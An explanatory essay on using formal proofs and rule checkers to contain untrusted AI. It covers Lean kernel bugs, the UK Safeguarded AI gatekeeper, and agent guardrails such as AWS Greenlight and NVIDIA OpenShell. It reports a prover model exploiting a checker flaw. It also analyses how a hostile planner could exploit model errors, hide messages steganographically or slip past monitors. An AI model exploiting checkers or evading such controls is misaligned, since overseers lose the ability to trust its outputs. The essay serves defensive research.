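According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

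On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, its models worked for an average of three hours on each result. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code failed because of a sign error.

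In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a traditional proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

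Anyone who believes a proof of this size has to trust the software. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the Proofs and Prompts article, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That seems right, although this authority is unusual because anyone can repeat the check. Repeating it may take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine the Fermat proof, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic provided. A firm that distrusts its planner would want to run the check on its own hardware.

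### Honest mistakes and hostile proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest author wants a valid proof but may make mistakes or use buggy tools, while malicious code "goes out of its way to trick or mislead the user". The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. As in AI control, this determines which test to apply, whether or not the AI system is hostile.

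Safeguards that work well against mistakes can be weak against deception. Volunteers review every contribution to Lean's main mathematical library. One of them, Yury Kudryashov, wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of Lean users' discussions, that their safeguards work well as long as nobody deliberately tries to fool them.

The manual recommends four checks, in increasing order of strictness.

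| Check | What it does | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in the editor | Show that the kernel has accepted a proof | The statement, and the authors of every library that the proof uses |
| List of axioms | Shows which assumptions the proof rests on | The statement, and the honesty of the libraries' authors |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | The statement, and that no library author is both malicious and very cunning |
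| Comparator | Compares the theorem with a trusted copy and rechecks the proof in isolation | The trusted copy, the isolation, comparator's own code, and at least one of the kernels |

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, but authors can add more. A planner that added "all bridges hold" could prove any route safe. The list of axioms a proof depends on shows any that were added, and it also shows an extra axiom if the proof is incomplete.

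Comparator checks proofs from authors who may be hostile. According to the instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the firm puts its statement in one file, names the theorem and lists the axioms it permits. The planner's proof goes in another file. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain any harmful code. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the result proves exactly the firm's statement from the permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through nanoda, a kernel that other programmers wrote independently in a different language.

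Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers runs the proof checker comparator on every solution. More permissive tools suit settings where the prover is less likely to be hostile. *verify proof*, a proof-checking service from the company Axiom, can permit all axioms whose names match a pattern, but its documentation advises against this for untrusted code.

An earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference recommended comparator for proof marketplaces and competitions with high rewards. The later edition adds "unaligned AI" to these examples and also adds support for a second kernel to the procedure.

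### Bugs in the checker

Some of the successes of *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), a language model for writing Lean proofs, relied on a flaw in the proof software. Jason Rute speculated in the Zulip Chat Archive that the model may have mistaken the faulty step for legitimate reasoning. That would not be surprising, because developers train such models by trial and error. If they reward whatever the checker accepts, a model can learn to use a flaw without aiming to deceive anyone.

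Bugs in the kernel are the most serious. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of one contradiction can accept a proof of anything. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed such a bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

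On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, that depended on another kernel bug. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July and the developers released a fix an hour later.

Nanoda did not have this bug. The newspaper's account of the Riemann proof gives independent kernels as a reason for confidence, since two versions are unlikely to contain the same mistake. If accidental errors slip past each of two unrelated kernels once in 1,000 times, they slip past both only about once in a million. But that multiplication is invalid if the proof's author looks for a separate bug in each kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Kumar demonstrated a single proof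 could exploit both the new bug and an unrelated one that nanoda's developers had only just fixed.

In September, the developers fixed three more flaws, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them as dangerous only when a proof comes from an untrusted source, because ordinary work would not trigger them. nanoda also accepted a false proof that exploited one of the flaws. Another flaw was in the general-purpose software that the kernel runs on, so sound checking depends on more code than the kernel itself. The same release stopped supporting old versions of an arithmetic library whose bugs could, in rare cases, make Lean's results wrong.

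The Go programs also went through a cycle of repairs and new attacks, but Lean's developers are in a better position. Lean's logic defines exactly which proofs are valid, so the developers can correct a faulty rule for every proof, not just those similar to the one that exposed it. They can also recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. The firm could recheck its stored certificates in the same way, but this would be too late for routes its lorries had already driven.

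### Whether the statement is the right one

Even a perfect kernel checks a proof only against the statement it receives. Xena gives the example of someone who tries to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when all three are zero. This mistake is fairly harmless, because the kernel will reject every attempted proof.

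A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the firm's definition of "the bridges on a route" produces an empty list whenever the route crosses a county boundary. The claim that every bridge on the list can hold the lorry is then trivially true, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena considers the corollary impressive. Still, a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

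People can usually read a statement much faster than its proof, but some statements are long. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, takes more than 10,000 lines beyond the standard library to state. Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most exotic groups.

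### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

A plan checker also has to do a lot of arithmetic, which can be slow if the kernel checks every step. Lean can hand a calculation to a faster compiled program and accept the result as an axiom. Comparator can't check such proofs, so the manual rules out this shortcut for proofs that need the strictest check.

Rounding causes a different problem. A computer that keeps only three significant digits might add ten boxes of 0.04 tonnes, one at a time, to a lorry of 26.0 tonnes. Each addition gives 26.04, which rounds back to 26.0. The computer would send the lorry over a bridge with a limit of 26.2 tonnes, although the loaded lorry weighs 26.4. A proof that the program adds weights correctly could be valid for exact numbers and still not apply to this computer.

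Real computers keep many more digits, but a search can still find cases where the tiny rounding error matters. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* for programs that verify neural networks. Such a program might try to prove that no small change to an image alters the label a network gives it. Many of these verifiers did not model rounding accurately. Jia and Rinard found an efficient way to search for inputs that contradicted the claims of a complete verifier, which should always settle the question given enough time. They also designed networks that caused wrong results from an incomplete verifier, which may leave some questions open. The second experiment is closer to the case of a hostile planner, because the network's supplier built it to mislead the verifier.

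The counterexamples in the first experiment came from synthetic images. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a counterexample for an unaltered natural image, within the range of changes the verifier had certified as safe.

One remedy is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number, always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. In the lorry example, the upper bound rises by 0.1 tonnes with each box and ends at 27.0. The true weight lies between 26.0 and 27.0 tonnes, and the computer rejects the bridge crossing. It would also reject a bridge with a limit of 26.5 tonnes that the lorry could safely cross. Like other sound over-approximations, interval arithmetic rejects some safe plans.

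In 2026, Lean's developers made it easier to reason directly about rounding by adding mathematical models of two kinds of floating-point number, the rounded numbers that most programs use. Authors can use such models to prove facts about the values a program will compute, instead of the values it would compute with unlimited precision.

### What no kernel can check

Engineers can close the gap between exact and rounded numbers because people designed computer arithmetic and wrote down its rules, but nobody has done that for how floods damage a particular bridge. Companies that use Lean to verify software face a milder version of this problem. As Metz reported in The New York Times, someone must specify how a program should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. Rule checkers built on automated reasoning also depend on their written rules.

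In a plan checker, the world model is part of the statement. The kernel, like any verifier, does not check whether the map is accurate. In pure mathematics, a person can judge whether the definitions are right by reading and understanding them, even if they run to 5,600 lines. But the firm's manager could read all 1,000 map entries and see nothing odd about the one for the flood-damaged bridge. A valid certificate for a route over that bridge would pass comparator and both kernels.

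A certificate could list every map entry its proof depends on, just as Lean lists the axioms a proof uses. Before the lorry left, the firm could then send surveyors to just the ten bridges on the route instead of all 1,000. The list would not help with facts missing from the map, such as a second lorry due on the same bridge at the same moment.

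## The gatekeeper in the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

A valid certificate does not show that the haulage firm's map is accurate, so the firm needs another reason to trust the map. The British research programme Safeguarded AI proposed that teams of people audit world models like this map before anyone relies on them. The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper.

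Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, called his design a gatekeeper. It would work roughly as follows.

1. AI assistants help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety specification. Teams of people audit the model.
2. Other AI systems adapt a powerful general model into a controller that is easier to verify, for example one that balances a power grid.
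3. AI systems search for a proof that the controller's chance of breaking the specification is below some limit. A formally verified checker then checks the resulting certificate.
4. While the controller runs, a monitor compares sensor readings with the model. A backup policy takes over if verification fails.

In this design the plan is usually a policy, which the verifier approves as a whole. Dalrymple also considered verifiers fast enough to check decisions as the system makes them. He looked for applications that scientists already understand well and where small differences in starting conditions don't make the outcome unpredictable. His candidates included delivery routing, so the haulage firm's problem is close to what ARIA had in mind.

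### Which parts allow for a hostile planner

Dalrymple wanted black-box AI systems to find the proofs used as certificates. Nobody would have to trust these systems, because a checker could verify their proofs, just as Lean's kernel can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. But he wasn't sure that AI could find full proofs for complicated systems, so he also considered certificates that record a run of random sampling. The checker would confirm that the record is valid and that the random numbers match a public source, known as a random beacon.

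The beacon matters if the planner may cheat. Suppose a route fails on 5 per cent of simulated trips. The chance that 100 random trips all succeed is only 0.6 per cent. But a planner that could try 1,000 sets of random numbers and submit the best one would have a 99.7 per cent chance of finding a set that produces no failures. With a beacon, the planner gets only one set, provided it must submit the route before the beacon publishes the numbers.

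The audited model is harder to classify. Dalrymple called such models the "root of trust" for the whole system, and people are supposed to audit them because nothing else in the design can. But AI assistants would write much of each model, extracting figures from spreadsheets, drawings and charts and suggesting corrections where the data looked inconsistent. The assistants, the provers and the controller could all be adapted copies of one frontier model. If that frontier model were hostile, the assistant filling in the firm's map might share the planner's aims.

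Nora Ammann, who worked on the programme from the start and later became its director, doesn't want to automate world modelling fully, because that would leave the model open to an AI system's mistakes or misalignment. She would use narrow assistants and keep the model simple enough for people to audit. That should help auditors find strange assumptions and missing causes, but they would be less likely to notice a bridge's weight limit entered as 30 tonnes instead of 15, since both numbers look reasonable. To catch that error, they would have to compare the entry with a survey that had not passed through the assistant.

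Dalrymple suggested feeding the verifier's counterexamples back to the controller during training, and excluding any action the verifier would reject. With an accurate model, this teaches the controller to be safe. But if the model overstates a bridge's capacity, the verifier never produces a counterexample for that bridge, and the controller doesn't learn to avoid it. A controller trained this way for ordinary performance would, like the optimising planner, drift towards model errors that save time.

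The monitor and the backup policy were mainly meant to handle accidents. Dalrymple wanted the monitor to detect unexpected differences between the real environment and the model, with particular attention to the claims a safety proof relies on. The monitor would catch a hostile planner only if the model error that the plan relied on showed up before the plan did harm.

The backup policy would trade performance for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. In an autonomous-vehicle example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup its own world model with weaker assumptions, which is a useful precaution against any planner. A backup that steers the lorry into the nearest lay-by relies on working brakes and an empty lay-by, but not on any assumption about bridges, so an error in the bridge data can't disable it unless the lorry is already on the bridge.

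### Levels 7 to 9 and the search for the worst case

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, where the proof is short enough for people to read. The programme aimed for Levels 7 to 9. These levels differ in what the firm knows if it must stop the verifier after a limited time.

| Level | What the verifier does | What the firm knows when it stops |
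|---|---|---|
| 7 | Searches first where failures seem most likely, and would cover every case if it ran forever | The worst case found so far |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered | The worst case found so far, and how much remains |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure | A limit that the true probability cannot exceed, if the model is right |

The search matters most for nondeterministic variables, which have no probabilities attached. Let *p*(*π*, *u*) be the probability, according to the model, that plan *π* breaks the specification when these variables have the value *u*. The firm needs to know the worst case,

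*P*(*π*) = max *p*(*π*, *u*) over all *u* in *U*.

An adversarial search tries one value after another, using each result to look for a worse one. If *s* is the highest probability it has found and *b* is a proven upper limit, then

*s* ≤ *P*(*π*) ≤ *b*.

Suppose *u* is the river level under a bridge, and the firm tolerates a 0.5 per cent chance of failure. The search finds a worst case of 0.4 per cent, so the firm would accept the route. But the true worst case is 0.9 per cent, at a river level the search has not tried. A Level 9 verifier might prove that the chance of failure is at most 1.2 per cent and reject the route. If the firm tolerated 1 per cent, that verifier would reject an acceptable route, because a sound upper bound is usually higher than the true worst case.

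Level 8 is less reassuring for nondeterministic variables than it sounds. Suppose the search has covered 99 per cent of the possible river levels. If the remaining levels had a combined probability of 1 per cent, they could add at most one percentage point to the risk. But a nondeterministic variable has no assigned probabilities, so the 1 per cent is only a share of the list of levels. The river might be at one of the unchecked levels every spring, and someone who could control the river would choose one of them.

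Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need Level 8, 9 or 10, but the programme accepted Level 7. Dalrymple explained in a revision of the first thesis that he had broadened the work to include estimates that become correct only in the limit, as long as they incorporated adversarial training.

In this kind of search, the opponent controls the river and is separate from the planner. The search still covers a hostile planner's influence on listed variables, such as how heavily the lorry is loaded, but it doesn't cover damage that the model leaves out. A Level 7 search may also miss some kinds of failure more often than others, and a hostile planner would favour routes that fail in those ways. A Level 9 bound removes that weakness but still doesn't cover damage outside the model.

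### Advocates who start from a hostile AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also worked on the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, explicitly make the security engineer's assumption. They call for a "security mindset" and for designs that stay safe against adversarial AI systems with at least human-level general ability. They treat the abilities of existing AI as the minimum a future adversary will have. They argue that malicious systems will very probably find the weak points in a design if no proof of its safety exists. People can check such a proof even if its author is hostile.

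Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to hardware, so that computers, drones and DNA synthesisers would execute a program or command only if it came with a proof that it met the rules. Hardware matters because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties that the proofs about the software did not cover. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose building larger systems from simple components, each with its own proof, starting with sensors and processors that are guaranteed to reveal tampering.

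Not all advocates of verification assume that errors are only accidental. But Tegmark and Omohundro are far more suspicious of the AI than of the world model. They write that people can precisely model the behaviour of physical, digital and even social systems. This is often true of digital systems, but it is much less plausible for social ones, where the model would contain many errors that a hostile planner could exploit.

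Omohundro has since described a more modest version. A safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences and a synthesiser would make only those, so the machine wouldn't need to predict which sequences are harmful. The firm does something similar when it restricts lorries to surveyed roads. In both cases checking is easier because people have already done the difficult part, deciding what to allow, but the result depends on the quality of their list.

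### Red-teaming as a weakness and as a tool

Dalrymple gave two reasons for not relying on red-teaming. It takes a lot of skilled people's time, so it does not scale well. And even ingenious people "cannot try everything", so a test that finds no problem gives little assurance about cases it did not cover. He made a similar point about evaluations that ask an AI system a fixed set of questions. He preferred a guarantee for an infinite family of starting conditions, which no number of separate tests could cover.

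His thesis also lists red-teaming among the activities that the programme's software should support, along with auditing models and reviewing proofs. Red-teaming could complement the proofs, despite the apparent inconsistency, by finding plans that pass the check but would still do harm. Each such plan would reveal an error that the proof could not.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann uses a red team's failure as evidence for verification. Her example is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood sustained red-teaming on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. This result is evidence about the assumptions behind the proofs, because sustained attacks would have had a fair chance of exposing a badly wrong model of the helicopter's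 computers.

### Leaving the planner with one acceptable plan

Before the second thesis, Ammann had proposed a way to limit an untrusted planner's ability to hide messages in its answers, a practice called steganography. Her proposal requires one proof that the plan meets the specification and another that no other plan does. The planner can then only give the single correct answer or decline to answer, which leaves it at most one bit of choice.

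If *k* plans are acceptable, a planner that must submit one of them has log₂(*k*) bits of choice, so 1,024 acceptable routes give it 10 bits. If it can also decline, it has log₂(*k* + 1) bits, which is exactly one bit when *k* is 1. Over 100 deliveries, 10 bits per delivery would be enough for a hidden message of about 125 characters, and one bit per delivery would be enough for about 12.

Fewer choices also make it harder for a hostile planner to exploit the model's errors. If one of the 1,024 routes crosses a bridge that the map overrates, an indifferent planner would choose that route about once in 1,024 deliveries, but a hostile planner could choose it every time. If the specification instead asks for the shortest route that is safe according to the map, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, only one route qualifies. The planner can then no longer detour over a bad bridge, so surveyors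 can concentrate on the roads that efficient routes use.

But the one qualifying route may itself cross a bad bridge, as the short road to a town that receives 40 per cent of the deliveries did in the earlier example. A planner that must submit the shortest route can only give the same answer as the optimising planner or decline. Over 100 deliveries, it could submit the 40 dangerous routes and refuse the other 60, so that every route the firm received was dangerous. The firm might notice so many refusals, but perhaps only after it had sent a lorry on a dangerous route.

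Real plans can meet Ammann's condition when the task has a single best answer and someone can prove it. For a trip to one destination, the planner can supply the shortest distance from the depot to every junction, and a simple program can use these figures to confirm that no route is shorter than the one proposed. A round with ten stops has 3,628,800 possible orders, or 21.8 bits of choice if all are acceptable, and proving that one order is the shortest can take much more work. Dalrymple wanted the programme's proof language to handle certificates from branch-and-bound, a method that rules out whole groups of options at once. Such certificates would suit this kind of problem.

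Many tasks cannot meet the condition, because there are countless acceptable ways to steer round a corner, write a program or answer a letter. Ammann suggests a weaker version that limits how much choice the planner has. For instance, the firm might accept any of the eight shortest safe routes, which leaves the planner three bits of choice. One reader asked her how much economically valuable work could meet the strict version. Routing and scheduling problems with exact scores could, at least if they are small, but they are a limited share of what people want from AI.

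### Whether anyone can build a good enough model

Ammann's proposals all depend on an adequate world model, and two critics doubt that anyone could build one for the threats that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs concern systems of symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain design errors in its onboard computer system, but they didn't prove that it would land. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, according to an analysis that Dickson cites.

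Ammann replies that a model can support a proof without being exact. A model might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If this is true, a proof can use it, even though the model doesn't specify the actual temperature. The proof needs a sound over-approximation, and she adds that engineers can often find a useful level of abstraction. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to model. Three extra springs in the simulation were good enough for the robot to beat most people.

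She acknowledges that the springs' error had no proven limit. The robot is therefore good evidence against the claim that useful models are impossible, but weaker evidence against the claim that guarantees are impossible. An opponent who worked out which shots the springs modelled inaccurately could keep playing them, just as the Go adversary kept exploiting KataGo's mistakes.

Dickson's second objection concerns complexity. He thinks predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it in a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions for such a simulation would be just as hard. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain.

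Ammann answers that a cautious check could test only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus would not be able to infect anyone. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution. This narrows the problem, but Dickson had already noted that infection isn't the only way a DNA sequence might do harm. Even a perfect model of infection would therefore not yet be a sound over-approximation of harm.

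The advocates argue that testing is unreliable because an opponent may find what testers missed. Dickson's most telling point about a hostile planner is that an approximate model has the same problem. An opponent good enough to make testing unreliable may also be good enough to find where the model departs from reality.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, and turned down an offer to co-author it. He finds it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound over-approximations that are also informative. The firm could easily build an uninformative one by giving every bridge a strength of between 0 and 60 tonnes. That range would certainly contain the true strength, but no lorry could be cleared to leave the depot. He also complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but frontier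 AI in general to argue that it is important.

Ammann doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots or to suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She expects it to suit power grids and supply chains, and to secure software even if it went no further. She compares it with AI control because both try to contain and use powerful, untrusted AI systems without necessarily making them trustworthy. The remaining disagreement is whether the ranges in a model of a grid or a supply chain can be wide enough to contain the true values and narrow enough to let useful plans through. Argument alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on the particular system being modelled.

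Ammann presented runtime monitoring as a further layer of defence in case the model doesn't match the world. Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless" if the guarantee were real. Ammann's argument is stronger, since the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring tests whether it is. But the objection is a natural response to the word "guarantee". Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach vaporware, a product that is announced but never delivered, and said a demonstration would persuade him more than further papers would. A supporter replied that the paper was less than a year old.

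### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA had meant to provide such a demonstration. The first thesis promised at least one system, in a field such as grid balancing or clinical trials, that would outperform existing operations and come with a quantitative guarantee. The programme then changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped choosing a team to develop the gatekeeper's specialised AI systems. He would probably have rejected every applicant anyway, but the last four or five frontier models had also all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities he needed would arrive without ARIA's help.

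ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this machine-learning work into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use these tools in training. He thought a trusted proof kernel would be harder for an AI system to trick than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The kernel bugs of 2026 show that a proof kernel can still be tricked.

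The change also affects whom the programme has to trust. Dalrymple had wanted one British institution to adapt the AI systems under strict security. If outside companies supply the models that write the proofs and help with the specifications, ARIA has less control over their training and more reason to treat their output as untrusted when checking it.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the web page of what is now a £59 million programme, the original projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general chat service. That plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which mattered because a gatekeeper protects only those who choose to use one. ARIA concluded that the assumption had turned out to be false.

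According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann in spring 2026 after almost three years in charge and stayed on as a technical adviser. Ammann writes in the second thesis that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims instead to make society more resilient by using AI to produce verified software and hardware faster than people could.

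The second thesis is more explicit about untrusted AI than the first. It assumes that AI systems can greatly speed up formal verification without being trusted "blindly", because a small trusted checker examines their proofs. As proofs grow, Ammann notes, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and audit carefully. She wants tools that point out hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. She also admits that how much AI can help people still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

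Cybersecurity suits this approach because it has real adversaries and models of computers can be unusually accurate. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from the code on millions of Android phones to the containment of AI agents. Ammann still lists power grids and supply chains as uses for the tools once they have matured, so the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for will have to wait, at least outside software.

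## Rule checkers for software agents in 2026

Companies already sell checks of this kind for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a program that issues refunds or one that changes flight bookings. In December 2026, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released a preview of Greenlight, a service that lets a company set rules for its agents and blocks any tool call that breaks them. The plan is the agent's sequence of tool calls, and the world model describes which calls the agent can make and under what conditions.

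ITWeb reported that Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, argued for Greenlight by pointing out that even a 0.1 per cent error rate adds up over 1,000 steps. The error bound uses the same arithmetic.

### From a sentence to a formula

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Help Net Security, 2026) and *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* (Computertrends, a Czech magazine) describe how a company would use the Greenlight service.

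1. A team chooses material for a language model to read, such as written procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. The language model drafts rules from it. People can also write rules themselves, in plain language.
2. Greenlight turns the rules into logical formulas.
3. An automated reasoner, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, looks for rules that conflict and for combinations of tool calls that break a rule. If it finds such a combination, it shows it as a counterexample. If the model contains none, the result is a proof.
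4. The team sees which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked, and approves or rejects the rule.
5. While the agent works, a program outside it checks each tool call against the approved rules and blocks whatever no rule permits.

In January 2026, Marc Brooker (2026) of AWS published a sample rule for a gateway that Greenlight can now use. The rule lets an agent issue a refund if the amount is below 500. To prove that no refund can reach 500, the reasoner checks whether any amount *a* satisfies both *a* < 500 and *a* ≥ 500. None does, so the proof covers every possible amount, while a tester could try only some of them.

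The agent's tool calls pass through the gateway, and Brooker wrote that rules placed there stay true "no matter what the agent does". This is the right way to treat an agent that may be hostile, because the check covers any call the agent might attempt, whatever its aims, much as the ACAS X proofs covered any flight path within the limits. AWS notes that for this to work on a large scale, the rules have to be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

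In March, Brooker argued that agents need rules because they are "persistent problem solvers" that adapt and work around problems. He does not assume that they are hostile. The agent he describes resembles the optimising planner, which can do damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

### What the proof leaves out

Garman said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation or any way an agent can break a specified rule". In its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, AWS claims that companies can trust agents under Greenlight "with even high-stakes tasks". Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, was more careful, telling Computertrends that a proof holds only for the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one tool among several.

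One of Bice's examples shows how much that condition matters. He suggested that an airline could have a rule against ever leaving a passenger stranded. A formula about tool calls can't express that directly, so the airline might settle for a rule that the agent may cancel a booking only after making another. If the agent moves a passenger to a flight that is then grounded by fog, the passenger is stranded even though the agent followed the rule. An indifferent agent would occasionally do this, but a hostile agent with access to the weather forecast could do it far more often.

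Garman's claim about misinterpretation is also doubtful, because a language model translates the rules. According to *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka ajanları matematikle durdurulacak*, on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, Greenlight presents its suggestions in ordinary language and writes the technical version in the background, where developers can inspect it. A manager who approves only the ordinary-language version is trusting the translation. The reasoner can't detect a difference in meaning between that version and the formula, just as Lean's kernel checks a proof only against the statement it receives.

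AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives advice on how to write rules for translation, which suggests that the wording affects the result. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), which covers a related product that checks chatbots' answers, states that the quality of the results "depends on how well a policy is defined".

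If the team can see which recorded calls a rule would block, it should notice when a rule is too strict, because that rule would block calls that ordinary work needs. It is less likely to notice when a rule is too loose, unless the records happen to include a harmful call. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that the reasoner also searches for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. But it can identify an action as unintended only if the company has somehow ruled it out.

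Rules about single calls can miss what several calls do together. The refund rule, for instance, limits each refund but not the day's total. AWS addresses this in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox where Greenlight's rules can run. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), the agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic pass through four checkpoints, which all write to one history. A rule can use that history to cap payments at $100 a day, or to block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data. The haulage firm could use such a rule to stop its planner from booking two lorries onto the same bridge at once.

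However, if a user gives the agent direct access to a file, the operating system controls that access, and the history does not include the agent's reads and writes. A rule that depends on whether the agent has read that file will not work unless the user makes the agent go through the checkpoints instead.

The enforcing code can also fail. In October, Brooker acknowledged that Strands Box relies on more trusted code than other designs, including complex interpreters, and that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". His promise in January that a rule at a gateway holds whatever the agent does also depends on the gateway working.

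### A containment query solved by hand

The chip company NVIDIA has a similar sandbox, OpenShell. A supervisor outside the agent's workspace checks outgoing requests, and can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. OpenShell also has a policy prover, which checks whether a policy's permissions stay within boundaries the operator has set. According to zredlined (2026), the developer who submitted code for the prover in April, it checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write where the operator meant it only to read.

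The prover uses Z3, a general-purpose solver that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. A small case is easy to solve by hand. Suppose the haulage firm lets its agent read from a map service, and both read from and write to a booking system. Let *s* be the service and *a* the action. The policy permits a request if

(*s* = map and *a* = read) or *s* = booking.

The firm wants the agent to write only to the booking system. A violation is therefore a permitted request for which

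*a* = write and *s* ≠ booking.

A request violates the policy only if *a* = write and *s* ≠ booking. Every permitted request either has *s* = map and *a* = read, which rules out the first condition, or has *s* = booking, which rules out the second. The permissions therefore stay within the boundary.

Suppose the firm connects a traffic service whose default settings let users both read and report accidents. This adds the alternative *s* = traffic to the policy, with no condition on *a*. The policy now permits a request with *s* = traffic and *a* = write, which breaks the boundary, so the solver returns it as a counterexample. The firm can add the condition *a* = read and run the query again. NVIDIA's prover accounts for access that service providers contribute, which someone reading only the firm's own rules could easily miss.

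With three services and two actions, the firm could check all six possible requests. A solver becomes useful when a policy has hundreds of conditions, or when the conditions involve quantities such as the refund amount.

The proof covers every plan, because a plan is a series of requests and no permitted request crosses the boundary. But the agent has permission to write to the booking system, and could use that permission to send a lorry over the flood-damaged bridge. The prover models permissions, but not what happens in the world when the agent uses them.

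### World models for language-model plans

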